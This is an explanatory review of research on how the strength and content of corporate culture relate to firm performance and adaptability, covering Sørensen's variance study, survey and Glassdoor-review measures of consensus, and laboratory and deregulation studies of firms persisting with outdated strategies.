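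This method works only if the mean equation predicts returns reasonably well. If strong cultures raised returns by 3 points every year but the mean equation left culture out, a strong-culture firm would beat its prediction by 3 points each year. Its average squared error would be 9, so it would look unreliable even though it was perfectly steady.

The variance equation is log-linear, which means that it predicts the logarithm of the variance. In such an equation, a stronger culture multiplies the variance by a positive factor, so the predicted variance can shrink but never falls below zero. An ordinary linear equation could instead subtract 5 for a strong culture, which would give a company with a variance of 3 an impossible variance of -2.

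Sørensen found that an increase of one standard deviation in culture strength was associated with almost 30% less variance in return on invested capital. That increase is roughly the difference between a company with a culture of average strength and one with a noticeably strong culture.

The typical miss shrinks by less than 30%, because variance is in squared units. If an ordinary company's returns typically miss the prediction by 5 percentage points, the strong-culture company's miss it by about 4.2. The risk of a very bad year falls by more. If both companies have an expected return of 10% and their misses follow a bell curve, the chance of losing money in any given year is 2.3% for the ordinary company and 0.8% for the strong-culture company.

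### How the benefit fades

Sørensen added an interaction term to test whether this benefit depends on volatility. In an industry with a volatility score of 1, shares typically fall 10% when the stock market falls 10%. Packaged food scores 0.741 and computers score 1.317, so their shares would typically fall about 7% and 13%, respectively.

In Sørensen's basic model of returns, one additional point of culture strength changes the logarithm of the variance by

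−1.816 + 1.428 × volatility

For packaged food this comes to −1.816 + 1.428 × 0.741, or −0.758. One standard deviation of culture strength is 0.79 points, so the change for a noticeably strong culture is 0.79 × −0.758, or −0.599. Since e^(−0.599) is 0.55, the strong-culture company has 45% less variance. For computers, the same steps give a change of +0.051 and a factor of 1.05, or 5% more variance, which is practically no difference. The table also includes two volatility scores that aren't tied to particular industries.

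| Volatility | Effect of one point of culture strength on log variance | Variance with a culture one standard deviation stronger | Typical miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.741 (packaged food) | −0.758 | 45% less | 26% smaller |
| 1.000 | −0.388 | 26% less | 14% smaller |
| 1.150 | −0.174 | 13% less | 7% smaller |
| 1.317 (computers) | +0.065 | 5% more | 3% larger |

The estimated benefit reaches zero at a volatility of about 1.27. Above that, the equation predicts that a strong culture makes returns less reliable. At a volatility of 1.5, for example, the variance would be 29% higher.

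However, few of the 18 industries are at the volatile end. Sørensen's equation is a straight line whose slope depends heavily on the calmer industries. A line that slopes upward will eventually cross zero, whether or not real companies behave that way. The benefit might instead level off at a small positive amount, and there are too few volatile industries to tell. The evidence that the benefit shrinks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it disappears, and there is hardly any evidence that it becomes a harm.

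Sørensen found no support for the remaining hypothesis, that a strong culture does less for average performance as volatility increases. On these estimates, a computer company with a strong culture would have had returns about as uneven as its rivals', with no sign of an added penalty to its average return. The study therefore does not show that strong cultures cost companies money in turbulent times, but it does not rule this out, since an effect on average returns would also be hard to detect with so few volatile industries.

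### Did steady profits make the cultures look strong?

The companies' results may have influenced the ratings. Executives know roughly how their rivals are doing, and a company with steady profits looks like one where everybody knows what to do. Steady profits can also strengthen a culture. A company that has had no bad years has little reason to lay off experienced staff, bring in an outsider as chief executive or abandon its old policies. In either case, reliable performance would cause the high score rather than result from a strong culture.

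Sørensen's design deals with the simplest version of this problem, in which executives assume that profitable companies have strong cultures. That assumption would link high ratings to high average returns, but it would not by itself link them to low variance, because the mean equation separates the level of returns from the spread around it. Executives are also more likely to have noticed whether a rival's returns were high than how much they varied.

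Sørensen found the link between strong cultures and steady results mainly in calmer industries. This pattern could arise even if steady results simply made cultures look strong. That effect might not appear in every industry, because executives may interpret uneven results differently in different industries. When a food company has an erratic few years, its rivals may suspect poor management. When a computer company does, its rivals may blame the market, because their own results have been erratic too. Uneven results would then damage a company's reputation for a strong culture only in calm industries.

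Ratings from before the period studied would help, especially if researchers could follow the same companies as their scores changed. Sørensen had one score per company and had to treat it as valid for all six years. Cultures may well be stable enough for this. *Set in Stone* attributes most of the variation in corporate culture to lasting differences between companies that date from around their founding. But that finding concerns what companies value, and agreement about those values could weaken even if the values stayed the same.

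Random errors in the ratings are less of a worry. If some executives guessed, their guesses would usually make the link between culture and reliability look weaker than it is, so the true effect could be larger than 30%.

### Six years of returns

Six years of data give only a rough estimate of a company's variance. If the true variance is 10, and the company's misses follow a bell curve and are unrelated from year to year, the variance calculated from six of them will fall between about 2 and 26 in 95% of cases. Many of these errors cancel out across a large sample, so Sørensen could still detect an average difference between companies. But the figures for an industry with only a few companies are not much more reliable than those for a single company.

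The years studied also included US recessions in 1980 and 1981–82, so companies that coped well with a recession would look particularly reliable. It is unclear whether the same companies would have been the reliable ones in a decade of growth.

The short period matters even more for the argument about slow learning. In the imaginary shoe department, sales might decline by a small, predictable amount each year as customers' tastes changed. The store could look very reliable over six years, and the damage from its outdated belief might not appear until the tenth or fifteenth year. Sørensen's data could show that strong-culture companies had trouble with sudden changes, but could easily fail to show a slow failure to adapt.

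### Do share prices measure change?

The argument about learning concerns changes that make a company's beliefs wrong. Sørensen's measure of volatility is broader, since an industry's shares can move strongly with the market just because its customers buy less in a recession. A carmaker may sell far fewer cars one year and recover two years later with the same designs, factories and sales methods, without its managers having to unlearn anything.

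The measure can also miss real change. If a new technology or regulation transforms an industry while the wider economy is calm, the industry's shares may swing widely but with little relation to the market. Its volatility score could then stay low even though its companies' old methods had become useless.

Share prices do have the advantage of being available for every industry on the same scale, and they reflect what investors expect, whereas accounts describe past results. Computers also score high on this measure, as an industry with quickly changing technology should. But the computer industry differs from packaged food in many other ways, including how fast it grew and how its companies competed. With only 18 industries, it is hard to be sure that volatility, rather than another of these differences, explains why the benefit of a strong culture varied.

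Burt's work raises this problem, since competition might be one of the differences that matter. The Chicago Booth article reports that strong cultures go with more stable performance in highly competitive industries, such as airlines, motor vehicles and clothing, and with more erratic performance in pharmaceuticals, retail and personal care. This appears to contradict Sørensen, whose results suggest that a strong culture does little to steady performance in a volatile industry such as airlines.

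However, the article and Sørensen define stability differently. The article calls a company's performance stable if its shares rise and fall with the market from day to day, while Sørensen counts an industry as volatile if its shares move strongly with the market. An airline whose shares always rose or fell by exactly one and a half times as much as the market would be perfectly stable by the article's definition, but an industry full of such airlines would be highly volatile by Sørensen's. Neither definition shows whether the airlines' profits were steady, so the article cannot settle whether Sørensen was right about the airlines.

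### Cash flow and company size

The results for operating cash flow are less robust than those for returns. The estimated effect of a strong culture on this measure changes sign depending on whether the model controls for company size.

There is a good case for including company size in the model. A large company's cash flow usually rises and falls by more dollars than a small one's. If companies with strong cultures also tend to be larger or smaller than others, leaving size out of the model would mix its effect with that of culture. The problem is less severe for return on invested capital, which is a percentage.

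Even so, a result deserves less confidence if it reverses when one variable is added to the model. Size might also affect the ratings, because executives know more about their largest rivals and may find it easier to describe their "style". And if a strong culture helped a company grow, controlling for size would remove part of the culture's effect. This weakness matters because cash flow was meant to check whether accounting explained the steadier returns. If strong-culture companies were simply better at smoothing their reported profits, their returns would look steadier but their cash flow might not.

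### A simpler explanation for the fading benefit

Slow learning is Sørensen's explanation for why the reliability benefit fades in volatile industries, but the study did not measure learning, and other explanations fit the same figures. It has no data on how many new ideas companies tried, how soon they noticed that customers had changed or how long they kept methods that no longer worked.

One of them is arithmetic. Some of the variation in a company's results comes from inside it, for example when one branch serves customers well and another badly. The rest comes from outside events. Suppose a strong culture halves the variance from inside and leaves the variance from outside unchanged.

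| | Inside | Outside | Total | Total with a strong culture | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm industry | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Volatile industry | 8 | 32 | 40 | 36 | 10% |

In both industries, the strong culture lowers the variance by 4. The reduction falls from 40% to 10% only because outside events account for more of the total variance in the volatile industry. A log-linear equation measures percentage changes, so it would make the benefit of a strong culture appear to fade, even though the strong-culture companies in this example adapt exactly as fast as the others.

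The mean equation may remove some of the outside variation, such as the predictable effects of an industry-wide slump, but it cannot remove the effects of events that hit one company harder than another. Such events are probably also more common in volatile industries.

This arithmetic can shrink the benefit of a strong culture toward zero but cannot make a strong culture harmful. If strong-culture companies in volatile industries had much less reliable results than their rivals, slow learning could explain the difference but the arithmetic could not. Sørensen's estimate for computers is 5% more variance, which is too close to zero to decide between the two explanations.

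### How later papers describe the result

Later researchers often describe Sørensen's study as if it had confirmed more than it did. Chatman and colleagues first write that the performance of strong-culture firms "may be worse or less reliable" in dynamic environments. A few pages later they call it "ultimately weaker", crediting Sørensen with confirming the prediction that failed. They then try to resolve a conflict between findings that strong cultures improve performance and findings that strong cultures reduce it in turbulent conditions. Their idea about adaptability may be right, but Sørensen's data contribute less to that conflict than they suggest.

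Marchetti and Puranam summarize the result by calling strong cultures "less effective in highly volatile sectors". This is correct if "effective" means making returns more even, but many readers will take it to mean profitable. Brahm and Poblete cite the study among work showing that a strong culture limits diversity and so a company's capacity to explore and adapt. Sørensen made a similar argument, but his data included no measure of diversity, exploration or adaptation.

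In the early 1980s, American companies with stronger cultures, as rated by executives at rival companies, had steadier returns on capital than other companies. The difference was smaller in industries whose shares moved more strongly with the stock market.

### The search for a replication

No one seems to have directly replicated the study as of 2026. One obstacle has been the work of measuring culture at enough companies. Kotter and Heskett needed busy executives to fill in questionnaires about their rivals, and covering many industries again would take a similar effort.

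Online reviews may have removed that obstacle. Marchetti and Puranam built a measure of cultural strength from 2.9 million reviews that employees posted on Glassdoor between 2008 and 2020. The reviews cover about 95,000 companies in 68 industries, which should include many more volatile industries than Sørensen had. Researchers could combine such a measure with company accounts to run a similar test on more recent data, although many of the companies are probably private and do not publish detailed accounts. The test would use the views of employees instead of rivals, which avoids some of the old problems but adds another, since employees choose whether to write a review.

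A large shock offers another way to test the idea. *Organizational Culture and Firm Performance Under Environmental Volatility* (Gelfand et al., 2024) is a plan to use millions of Glassdoor reviews to study how culture affected companies' financial resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic. A journal had conditionally accepted the plan by December 2024. The pandemic is a better example of change than a volatile share price, because within weeks it altered what customers wanted and how employees could work. Also, no company's culture had caused it.

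However, the plan concerns resilience, which differs from reliability. A company might keep its average profits up through the pandemic while swinging between very good and very bad quarters, and another might make small, steady losses throughout.

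## Employee surveys and online reviews

Employees, unlike rival executives, see a company's culture from the inside. Researchers have surveyed them, and more recently analyzed their online reviews, to see whether companies perform better when employees agree about the culture. Nearly all of this work is about average performance, so it can't confirm or overturn Sørensen's finding about steadier returns. It is more useful for judging whether agreement hurts a company that needs to change.

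### Consistency for profit, adaptability for growth

In 1992, Gordon and DiTomaso compared US insurance companies using survey data from 850 managers. According to Kotrba and colleagues, insurers with strong cultures did better in the short term, and so did insurers with adaptable cultures. Gordon and DiTomaso measured adaptability with questions about innovation, risk-taking and readiness to act. The effective sample is smaller than 850, because all the managers at one insurer share the same financial results.

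Denison (1984), in *Bringing Corporate Culture To the Bottom Line*, followed companies for longer, combining surveys of 43,747 employees at 34 large American companies with five years of financial results. Companies whose employees thought work was sensibly organized, with clear goals and methods that changed with conditions, often had twice the return on investment of other companies. Companies that involved employees in decisions had no clear advantage in the first two years, but from the third year their returns were two or three times as high as the others'. A two-year study would have missed this advantage, and could also miss a harm that took as long to appear.

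Denison's scores are averages, which hide disagreement. A company where everyone answers 3 out of 5 on a question gets the same score as one where half the staff answer 1 and half answer 5. The companies surveyed were also clients that had chosen to use the survey, and they typically performed slightly better than their competitors.

Later surveys asked about agreement directly. In *Toward a Theory of Organizational Culture and Effectiveness*, Denison and Mishra (1995) studied 764 organizations and found that consistency and a clear mission were the better predictors of profitability, while adaptability and employee involvement were strong predictors of growth. This resembles March's trade-off, since agreement seems to help a company earn more from what it already does. But a company can be both consistent and adaptable, and results for each trait alone don't show how such companies perform.

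### Consistent and adaptable companies

Kotrba and colleagues studied combinations of cultural traits, using surveys completed by 88,879 people at 137 public companies between 1995 and 2005. Fifteen of the survey's 60 statements were about consistency, including whether the company had shared values, could reach agreement and coordinated its departments well. Another 15 were about adaptability, meaning the company's ability to create change, respond to customers and learn.

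These statements measure how much agreement employees perceive, which may differ from the actual level of agreement. Only about 7% of the variation in individual answers about consistency came from differences between companies. The rest came from differences among colleagues, so people at the same company often disagreed about how much agreement there was. Some of this variation is the noise found in any questionnaire, and an average over hundreds of employees is still stable. But a high average doesn't mean that employees would describe the culture in the same way.

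The table shows how consistency related to performance at companies one standard deviation below and above the average for adaptability. A figure of 0.25 means that a one standard deviation increase in consistency was associated with an outcome a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The market-to-book ratio is a company's stock market value divided by its value in its accounts, and is high when investors expect growth.

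| Outcome | Effect of consistency, low adaptability | Effect of consistency, high adaptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market-to-book ratio, after one year | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| Sales growth, two to three years after the survey | −0.30 | +0.25 |
| Return on assets, after one year | +0.57 | +0.04 |

As Kotrba and colleagues expected, consistency helped market-to-book ratio and sales growth at adaptable companies and hurt both at the others, which were presumably consistent in resisting change. The pattern reversed for return on assets, which is profit as a share of everything a company owns. Consistency went with much higher profitability at unadaptable companies but only slightly higher profitability at adaptable ones.

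Kotrba and colleagues suggest that a company can raise its profits for a while by focusing on its internal workings and ignoring changes in the market. The imaginary shoe department could do this by spending nothing on experiments. Kotrba and colleagues expect such a company to lose market share eventually, but they measured return on assets for only two years, so their data can't show whether it does.

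The pattern was also inconsistent. It appeared in the market-to-book ratio after one year but not after two, and in sales growth only in the later of the two periods they examined. Kotrba and colleagues suggest that investors anticipated the growth, which is possible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. Involvement and mission showed much the same pattern as adaptability, and the traits were so closely correlated that the study provides little evidence about adaptability in particular. Two of the researchers, Kotrba and Denison, worked for the company that sells the survey, though it is some reassurance that they published a result that contradicted their own hypothesis.

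In a study of Turkish manufacturers discussed by Kotrba and colleagues, Yilmaz and Ergun found no benefit from having more consistency than adaptability. Companies whose adaptability exceeded their consistency reported faster growth in sales and market share. If that were generally true, a company that wanted to grow could tolerate a lot of disagreement.

### Sorting 54 statements

Chatman and colleagues compared employees' descriptions of their company rather than asking them whether they agreed. In fall 2009 they emailed alumni of three West Coast business schools who worked at large American technology firms. Each informant sorted 54 statements, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", into nine piles, from the least to the most characteristic of the firm's culture. The piles had to contain 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 9, 6, 4 and 2 statements. Because only two statements could go in the top pile,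 informants couldn't flatter their employer by rating everything highly.

Culture consensus was the similarity of the sorts within a firm, and scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. Chatman and colleagues calculated it with the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliably a group of informants would produce the same overall picture. In its usual form, with n informants whose sorts have an average correlation of r, the formula is

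n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This score can be misleading because it rises with the number of informants. If the average correlation is 0.2, a firm with 5 informants scores 0.56 and a firm with 30 scores 0.88, even though people agree equally at both. The number of informants varied widely, and the main analysis did not control for it. If Chatman and colleagues used the formula in this form, their measure of consensus partly reflects how many alumni answered the email.

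The adaptability score came from 11 of the statements. Seven raised it, including being innovative, taking risks, experimenting and moving fast. Being predictable, being careful, following rules and "making your numbers" lowered it. A cautious company therefore scores as less adaptable, even if it changes its plans whenever the evidence changes. An AI lab that was slow to release models but quick to drop a failing research program might get a middling score.

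Chatman and colleagues treat a firm's average adaptability score as the intensity of the norm. But the sorting task records how characteristic a norm is, not whether anyone objects when a colleague breaks it. Consensus can also be high in a culture that people dislike, for example when all the informants describe their firm as rule-bound and hate it for that. The study therefore measures only part of what makes a culture strong.

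The adaptability score matched other evidence about the firms. Firms with high scores used more words about adapting and innovating in their annual reports, and increased their research spending more over the next three years. Chatman and colleagues also measured five other aspects of culture, such as integrity and attention to detail, but none of them predicted either result.

### Agreement with and without adaptability

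Chatman and colleagues received 880 assessments from 56 firms, but could use only 39 of the firms to test their hypothesis. Of the other 17, two had responses only from overseas staff, 12 had too few informants, and three had since been acquired. For the 39 firms, they used culture in 2009 to predict financial results in 2012, controlling for results in 2009, the number of employees and whether the firm sold hardware, software or both.

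The interaction between consensus and adaptability was positive for net income (0.30), revenue (0.20) and operating cash flow (0.34), though the cash flow result was significant only at the 10% level. The table uses the published coefficients to estimate how four kinds of firm would perform compared with an average firm, in standard deviations of each outcome. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the mean.

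| Consensus | Adaptability | Net income | Revenue | Cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | +0.77 | +0.35 | +0.24 |
| High | Low | −0.07 | −0.31 | −0.14 |
| Low | High | −0.53 | −0.09 | −0.54 |
| Low | Low | −0.17 | +0.05 | +0.44 |

Chatman and colleagues conclude that consensus helped firms when the norm of adaptability was intense and hurt them when it was weak. Their estimates support the first claim for revenue, cash flow and net income. The evidence for the second is weaker, because unadaptable firms with high consensus had lower revenue and cash flow but about the same net income as those with low consensus. The follow-up tests compared more and less adaptable firms at the same level of consensus. They did not directly test whether consensus harmed unadaptable firms, which matters most for the argument that strong cultures are slow to adapt.

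The result for net income can be reconciled with the finding by Kotrba and colleagues that consistency barely helped the return on assets of adaptable companies, because return on assets is net income divided by assets. If a company doubles its assets from $100 million to $200 million and its net income rises from $10 million to $15 million, its net income has grown by half but its return on assets has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. Companies that are both adaptable and consistent may be growing without earning much more on each dollar of assets.

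Chatman and colleagues had not expected intense adaptability to be harmful where consensus was low. One possible reason is that teams adapt toward conflicting goals. In a software firm where everyone experiments but nobody agrees on what the firm is for, one team might remove features to cut the price while another adds them to attract richer customers, making the product worse even though both teams are adapting.

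To look for an explanation, the researchers built a rough measure of conflict and office politics from three of the 54 statements. Conflict was highest in firms with high consensus and high adaptability, which also had the best results. Chatman and colleagues infer that people in these firms used conflict constructively, as at Intel, while people in low-consensus firms let it get in the way. But the researchers didn't ask how people interpreted conflict, so this explanation is a guess. The harm is also inconsistent with the Turkish finding, and the high cash flow of firms with neither consensus nor adaptability is hard to explain. With so few firms, some of these patterns may be due to chance.

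### Thirty-nine firms

The final model used seven variables to explain the results of 39 firms. One or two unusual firms could change the estimates considerably, particularly for the interaction, which depends on firms that are high or low on both traits. The consensus scores make this worse. They averaged 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a "high" firm in the table, one standard deviation above the average, would score 0.99, higher than any firm in the sample. A few firms with very low scores may have had a lot of influence on the estimates.

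All the informants had attended one of three business schools, and 70% had an MBA. Their similar training could make them agree on how to describe a company even if its engineers and warehouse workers would not. But they knew their employers well, having worked for them for almost eight years on average.

Three years is also a short time, and 2009 was an unusual starting year because many companies were coming out of a recession. A culture that helped firms take advantage of the recovery might not help them notice that their main business was becoming obsolete. All but one of the 39 firms were in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, so the sample includes hardly any that had shrunk after failing to adapt.

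Chatman and colleagues tested whether good results had produced the cultures, rather than the reverse. If they had, results from 2006 to 2008 should have predicted the combination of consensus and adaptability in 2009. Only one of nine such tests was significant, and the combination's relationship with later results differed significantly from its relationship with earlier ones. These tests make it less likely that past success explains the finding, but they don't exclude a common cause, such as a promising product that made employees feel both united and inventive in 2009 and made money by 2012.

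The study can't refute Sørensen, because it measured only average results and covered one turbulent industry with no calm one for comparison. Chatman and colleagues suggest that the Kotter and Heskett ratings combined strong cultures that demanded uniform behavior, as at Quaker Oats, with strong cultures that encouraged change, as at Hewlett-Packard. If so, Sørensen's estimate for volatile industries would average two different effects. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody measured the content of those companies' norms at the time.

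### Can a culture of exploration change?

Sørensen had already objected to the idea that an adaptable culture solves the problem. If strong cultures are hard to change, a strong culture of exploration is hard to change too, and a company may need to stop exploring. Suppose the shoe department had built its identity on trying a new way of selling every month. Once it found one that worked, it would make more money by keeping and improving it. Staff who had joined for the experiments would feel betrayed, and might criticize colleagues who kept using the same method.

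A company's norm of adaptability may also not extend to its basic beliefs. Chatman and colleagues acknowledge that a company can innovate in its products and still fail to adapt when circumstances change. Their survey statements about experimenting and taking risks don't show which beliefs an employee may question.

An adaptable culture can change, as Hewlett-Packard's did. Bill Hewlett and Dave Packard created the company's adaptive culture in the 1940s, but it began moving toward a results-focused one under Carly Fiorina in 1999 and continued to do so under Mark Hurd until 2010. According to Stanford GSB (2014), O'Reilly, one of Chatman's co-authors, thought this shift had crippled the company's ability to grow and innovate. This is one company, and O'Reilly was explaining its troubles after they had happened. But if he is right, leaders who want to keep a norm of experimentation have to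 protect it even from sensible demands, such as hitting this quarter's targets.

### Disagreement between people and variety within them

Employees who agree with one another may each have a narrow or a broad view of how to work. Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) argue in *Duality in Diversity* that earlier research missed this distinction. A company where half the staff believe only in speed and half believe only in care contains the same two ideas as a company where everyone believes in both, but its staff will get in one another's way. The researchers expected disagreement between people to reduce profits, and a variety of ideas within each person to help innovation, because new ideas often combine old ones.

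They point to Netflix as a company that seems to aim for agreement on a broad set of values. It hires and fires for cultural fit, which should make employees think alike. But in its 126-page culture statement, Netflix asks employees to be selfless team members while warning that "adequate performance gets a generous severance package". An employee who took the whole statement seriously would have to keep both teamwork and individual performance in mind.

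The sorting task cannot measure this kind of variety, since every informant has to fill the same nine piles. Corritore and colleagues instead used 512,246 Glassdoor reviews of 492 public companies from 2008 to mid-2015. They took passages in which employees explicitly mentioned culture and used them to train a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They had it find 500 of these groups, or topics. One included "entrepreneurial", "initiative" and "spirit", and another included "quality", "product" and "quantity". The model then estimated what share of each review concerned each topic.

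To measure disagreement, Corritore and colleagues compared every pair of reviews of a company in the same quarter. If the two reviews have topic shares p and q, and m is the average of the two, the distance between them is

½ × Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q × log₂(q/m)

where Σ means adding up over all the topics. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the reviews have no topic in common. For a review that is 80% about speed and 20% about care, and another with the opposite shares, it is 0.28. The company's score is the average over all pairs.

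To measure variety within each person, they squared the topic shares in each review and added up the squares. The total is 1 for a review about a single topic and lower for one that covers several. They averaged these totals across the company's reviews and subtracted the natural logarithm of the average from 1, so that broader reviews give a higher score. Here is how the two measures would score three companies with four reviews each.

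| The four reviews | Disagreement between people | Variety within each person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two only about speed, two only about care | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| All half about speed and half about care | 0 | 1.69 |
| All only about speed | 0 | 1.00 |

Measured by consensus alone, the bottom two companies would have equally strong cultures. Corritore and colleagues would expect both to coordinate their work equally well, but they would expect the company where everyone thinks about both speed and care to be more inventive.

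Their results supported both predictions. One standard deviation more disagreement was associated with a return on assets about 0.35 percentage points lower in the following quarter, a substantial difference given the average of 1.45%. One standard deviation more variety within people was associated with a higher Tobin's Q, the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in the accounts. The difference was about 0.1 in the regressions, on an average of 1.78. (Corritore and colleagues give 0.25 elsewhere, which doesn't match those regressions.) Companies with more of this variety also filed more patent applications that were later approved, and their patents cited a larger number of earlier patents.

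The relationships held when the researchers compared only companies in the same industry and quarter with similar assets and numbers of reviews. They also held when both measures were in the same model. Disagreement did not predict innovation, and variety within people did not predict profits.

The link between agreement and profits is the most consistent result in this literature. Denison and Mishra found it with questionnaires for executives, Chatman and colleagues with a sorting task, and Corritore and colleagues with online reviews, so it probably doesn't depend on how researchers measure agreement. But all of these studies compare different companies. Corritore and colleagues could not test whether a company became more profitable as its employees came to agree, because the employees' descriptions changed too little over seven years.

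### What the reviews leave out

Employees can write about the same topic but hold different beliefs about it. One may write that the company moves fast and gets things done, and another that it moves too fast and breaks things. The model uses only the words in each review, not their order, so it may rate these reviews as very similar although the writers disagree about what matters most. It may also overstate disagreement. A driver and an accountant at the same company may write about different topics because they do different jobs, without disagreeing about anything. Larger companies had higher disagreement scores, which could partly reflect a wider range of jobs, although the researchers controlled for size.

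The measure of variety within people has a similar problem. A longer review has room for more topics, and the main models did not control for length. Mentioning many topics also doesn't show that a person can combine them or would change their mind about any of them.

The sample includes only people who chose to write a review, some of them to get full access to the site. Corritore and colleagues found no sign that the number or kind of reviewers changed with a company's performance, but they could not rule out every form of selection. Their measure of patent quality is also debatable, because a patent that cites many earlier ones may combine ideas from many places or may be a small improvement in a crowded field.

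Even with perfect measures, the study would only partly address whether agreement slows learning. Patents show that a company invents things, and a high Tobin's Q shows that investors expect it to grow, but neither shows that the company would notice if one of its central beliefs became false. Corritore and colleagues also did not test whether their results differed between calm and volatile industries.

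Still, variety within each person's beliefs suggests a way around March's problem. In his simulation, a member has only one belief about each fact, so agreement removes the alternatives. A real employee who thinks that most customers want attention, but that some would rather be left alone, can go along with colleagues without losing the second idea. A company full of such people might agree on how to work today and still have other ideas to try if that method stopped working. Nobody has yet shown that companies with this kind of culture adapt sooner.

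### What executives talk about

Other studies use text to measure the content of norms. Corritore and colleagues cite Popadak, who used employee reviews to score companies on features such as integrity and adaptability, and found that the scores matched those from established surveys. Luo, Zhou and Shon identified topics such as innovation and quality in Glassdoor reviews, and found that these topics were related to employee satisfaction and company performance.

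Researchers also study culture through earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. In *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning* (2021), Li, Mai and colleagues scored companies on how much executives used language related to innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. Li, Liu and colleagues used these scores in *The Role of Corporate Culture in Bad Times* (2021) to study the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies with what they call a strong culture did better than their peers and were more likely to develop new products and adopt digital technology.

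"Strong" here means scoring high on the five values, not agreement among employees, so this is not direct evidence that widely shared cultures help companies adapt to a sudden change. A chief executive who talks constantly about innovation and teamwork could give a company a high score even if its staff had never agreed on either. Since innovation is one of the five values, it is not very surprising that high-scoring companies developed more new products. The finding fits the argument that the content of norms matters in a crisis. To learn whether consensus helps or hurts, researchers would need to compare companies that value innovation equally but differ in how far their employees agree.

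## Company histories and experiments on outdated beliefs

The employee surveys compare companies with different cultures, but none of them tracks a particular belief from when it worked until after it stopped working. Experiments can do this in a single session, but only with small groups and simple tasks. Researchers can also trace a belief over decades through a company's history, but they usually choose companies because they already know what happened to them.

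### A private language for pictures

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) built a miniature culture in the laboratory. Two students, one playing a manager and the other an employee, each had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the manager learned which eight to describe, and the employee had to pick them out in the right order. Both earned more the faster they finished.

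The pairs did this for 20 rounds, swapping roles each time. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth, because the pairs had invented a shorthand. One pair began with a long description of two men and a woman looking at charts on computer screens, and eventually said only "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture after a professor who resembled someone in it, which meant nothing to a student who had never heard of him.

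Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs, keeping one manager and employee together and adding an employee from a different pair. The average time rose from 48 seconds to 130. All 11 merged groups became slower, and the familiar employee lost time too, because the manager had to stop and explain things to the new one. Over the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, the groups averaged 61 seconds, compared with 52 just before it. Five other groups had three members from the start and were as fast as the pairs, so the extra person does not explain the delay.

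The students had seen all the earlier times and were offered money for an accurate forecast, but they still expected the merger to go better than it did, predicting an average of 69 seconds when the actual figure was 86. They also blamed each other. Employees who changed managers rated the new manager's ability at 4.8 on a nine-point scale, after rating the old one's at 6.7. The shoe department made a similar mistake when it blamed falling sales on slacking.

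The merger clearly caused the delay, but not because anyone held a false belief. "PowerPoint" was as good a name for the picture as before, and the only problem was that the newcomer did not know the name. Everyone also knew that the merger had happened. The experiment therefore measures how long it takes people to adjust to a change they have already noticed, and provides little evidence about how quickly they notice one.

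Weber and Camerer did not vary the strength of the culture. They suspect that a more ingrained language would make a merger harder, but to test this they would have had to give some pairs more practice than others, say 20 rounds instead of five. Their figures give some reason to doubt it, since even in its first round a merged group took about half as long as beginners did. Knowing the pictures must have helped, but a language that only two of the three people shared was evidently no worse than having none.

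### Success before a change

In a larger experiment, the participants had to work out for themselves that a method no longer worked. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, had 168 final-year students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. The company started with 7% of its market and aimed for 25%. For the first eight years, the way to grow was to enter new markets, buy radio capacity and keep increasing spending on advertising and sales staff. The government then let companies compete across regional borders, and the market began to grow more slowly. Extra advertising and sales staff now brought in few customers and hurt profits, while price cuts and alliances worked well.

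The researchers randomly gave some students better advice at the start, which made them more successful in the early years. After the change, they were more likely than the other students to keep increasing their spending on advertising and sales staff. The standardized effect of early success on persistence was 0.40. Students who persisted also had larger drops in profit.

Most of the students knew that the rules had changed. When asked at the end whether the regulator had made decisions affecting the whole industry, they rated their agreement at 5.3 out of 7 on average. Students who were more aware of the change persisted with their method just as much as the others. They had noticed the change but had not concluded that their method was out of date.

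For $25,000 a time, the students could buy advice from executives who had supported the founder's ideas or from executives who had questioned them. Successful students bought about as much advice as the others, but slightly less of it from the critics. Students who consulted the critics persisted less. Success also made students more confident that advertising and sales staff would remain effective, and led them to set higher goals. Greater confidence and higher goals were both associated with more persistence. In a company with a strong culture, the critics may have left or stopped speaking up, which would make their advice harder to get than in the simulation.

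The researchers assigned the advice at random, so it must have caused the extra persistence. But the successful students had also been told what to do, and may have persisted because they trusted the advice rather than because they had done well. Giving everyone the same advice and varying their luck would have separated these two explanations. The fall in profits is less of a discovery, since the researchers wrote the formulas that made the old strategy fail. Every student also worked alone, so no colleagues could enforce a norm.

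### Airlines and truckers after deregulation

Audia and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two industries that the US government deregulated. They followed 25 airlines from 1974 to 1983 (deregulated in 1978) and 125 trucking companies from 1976 to 1985 (deregulated in 1980). They measured past success by a company's return on sales compared with the industry median over the five years before deregulation. They measured persistence by how little seven indicators of strategy, such as an airline's marketing costs per mile or a trucking company's average length of haul, varied in the five years after deregulation.

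| | 25 airlines | 125 trucking companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of past success on persistence | +0.83 | +0.24 |
| Effect of persistence on the change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 |

The effects are standardized and adjusted for company size, range of customers and whether the company had just replaced its chief executive. More successful companies changed less in both industries. Persistence was associated with a much larger fall in performance among airlines, but the result for trucking companies was significant only at the 10% level.

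The measure of persistence has a serious flaw. An airline that replaced its whole strategy at the start of 1979 and then kept to the new one would count as persistent because its indicators would have been very stable, while a company that tried one bad idea after another would count as adaptable.

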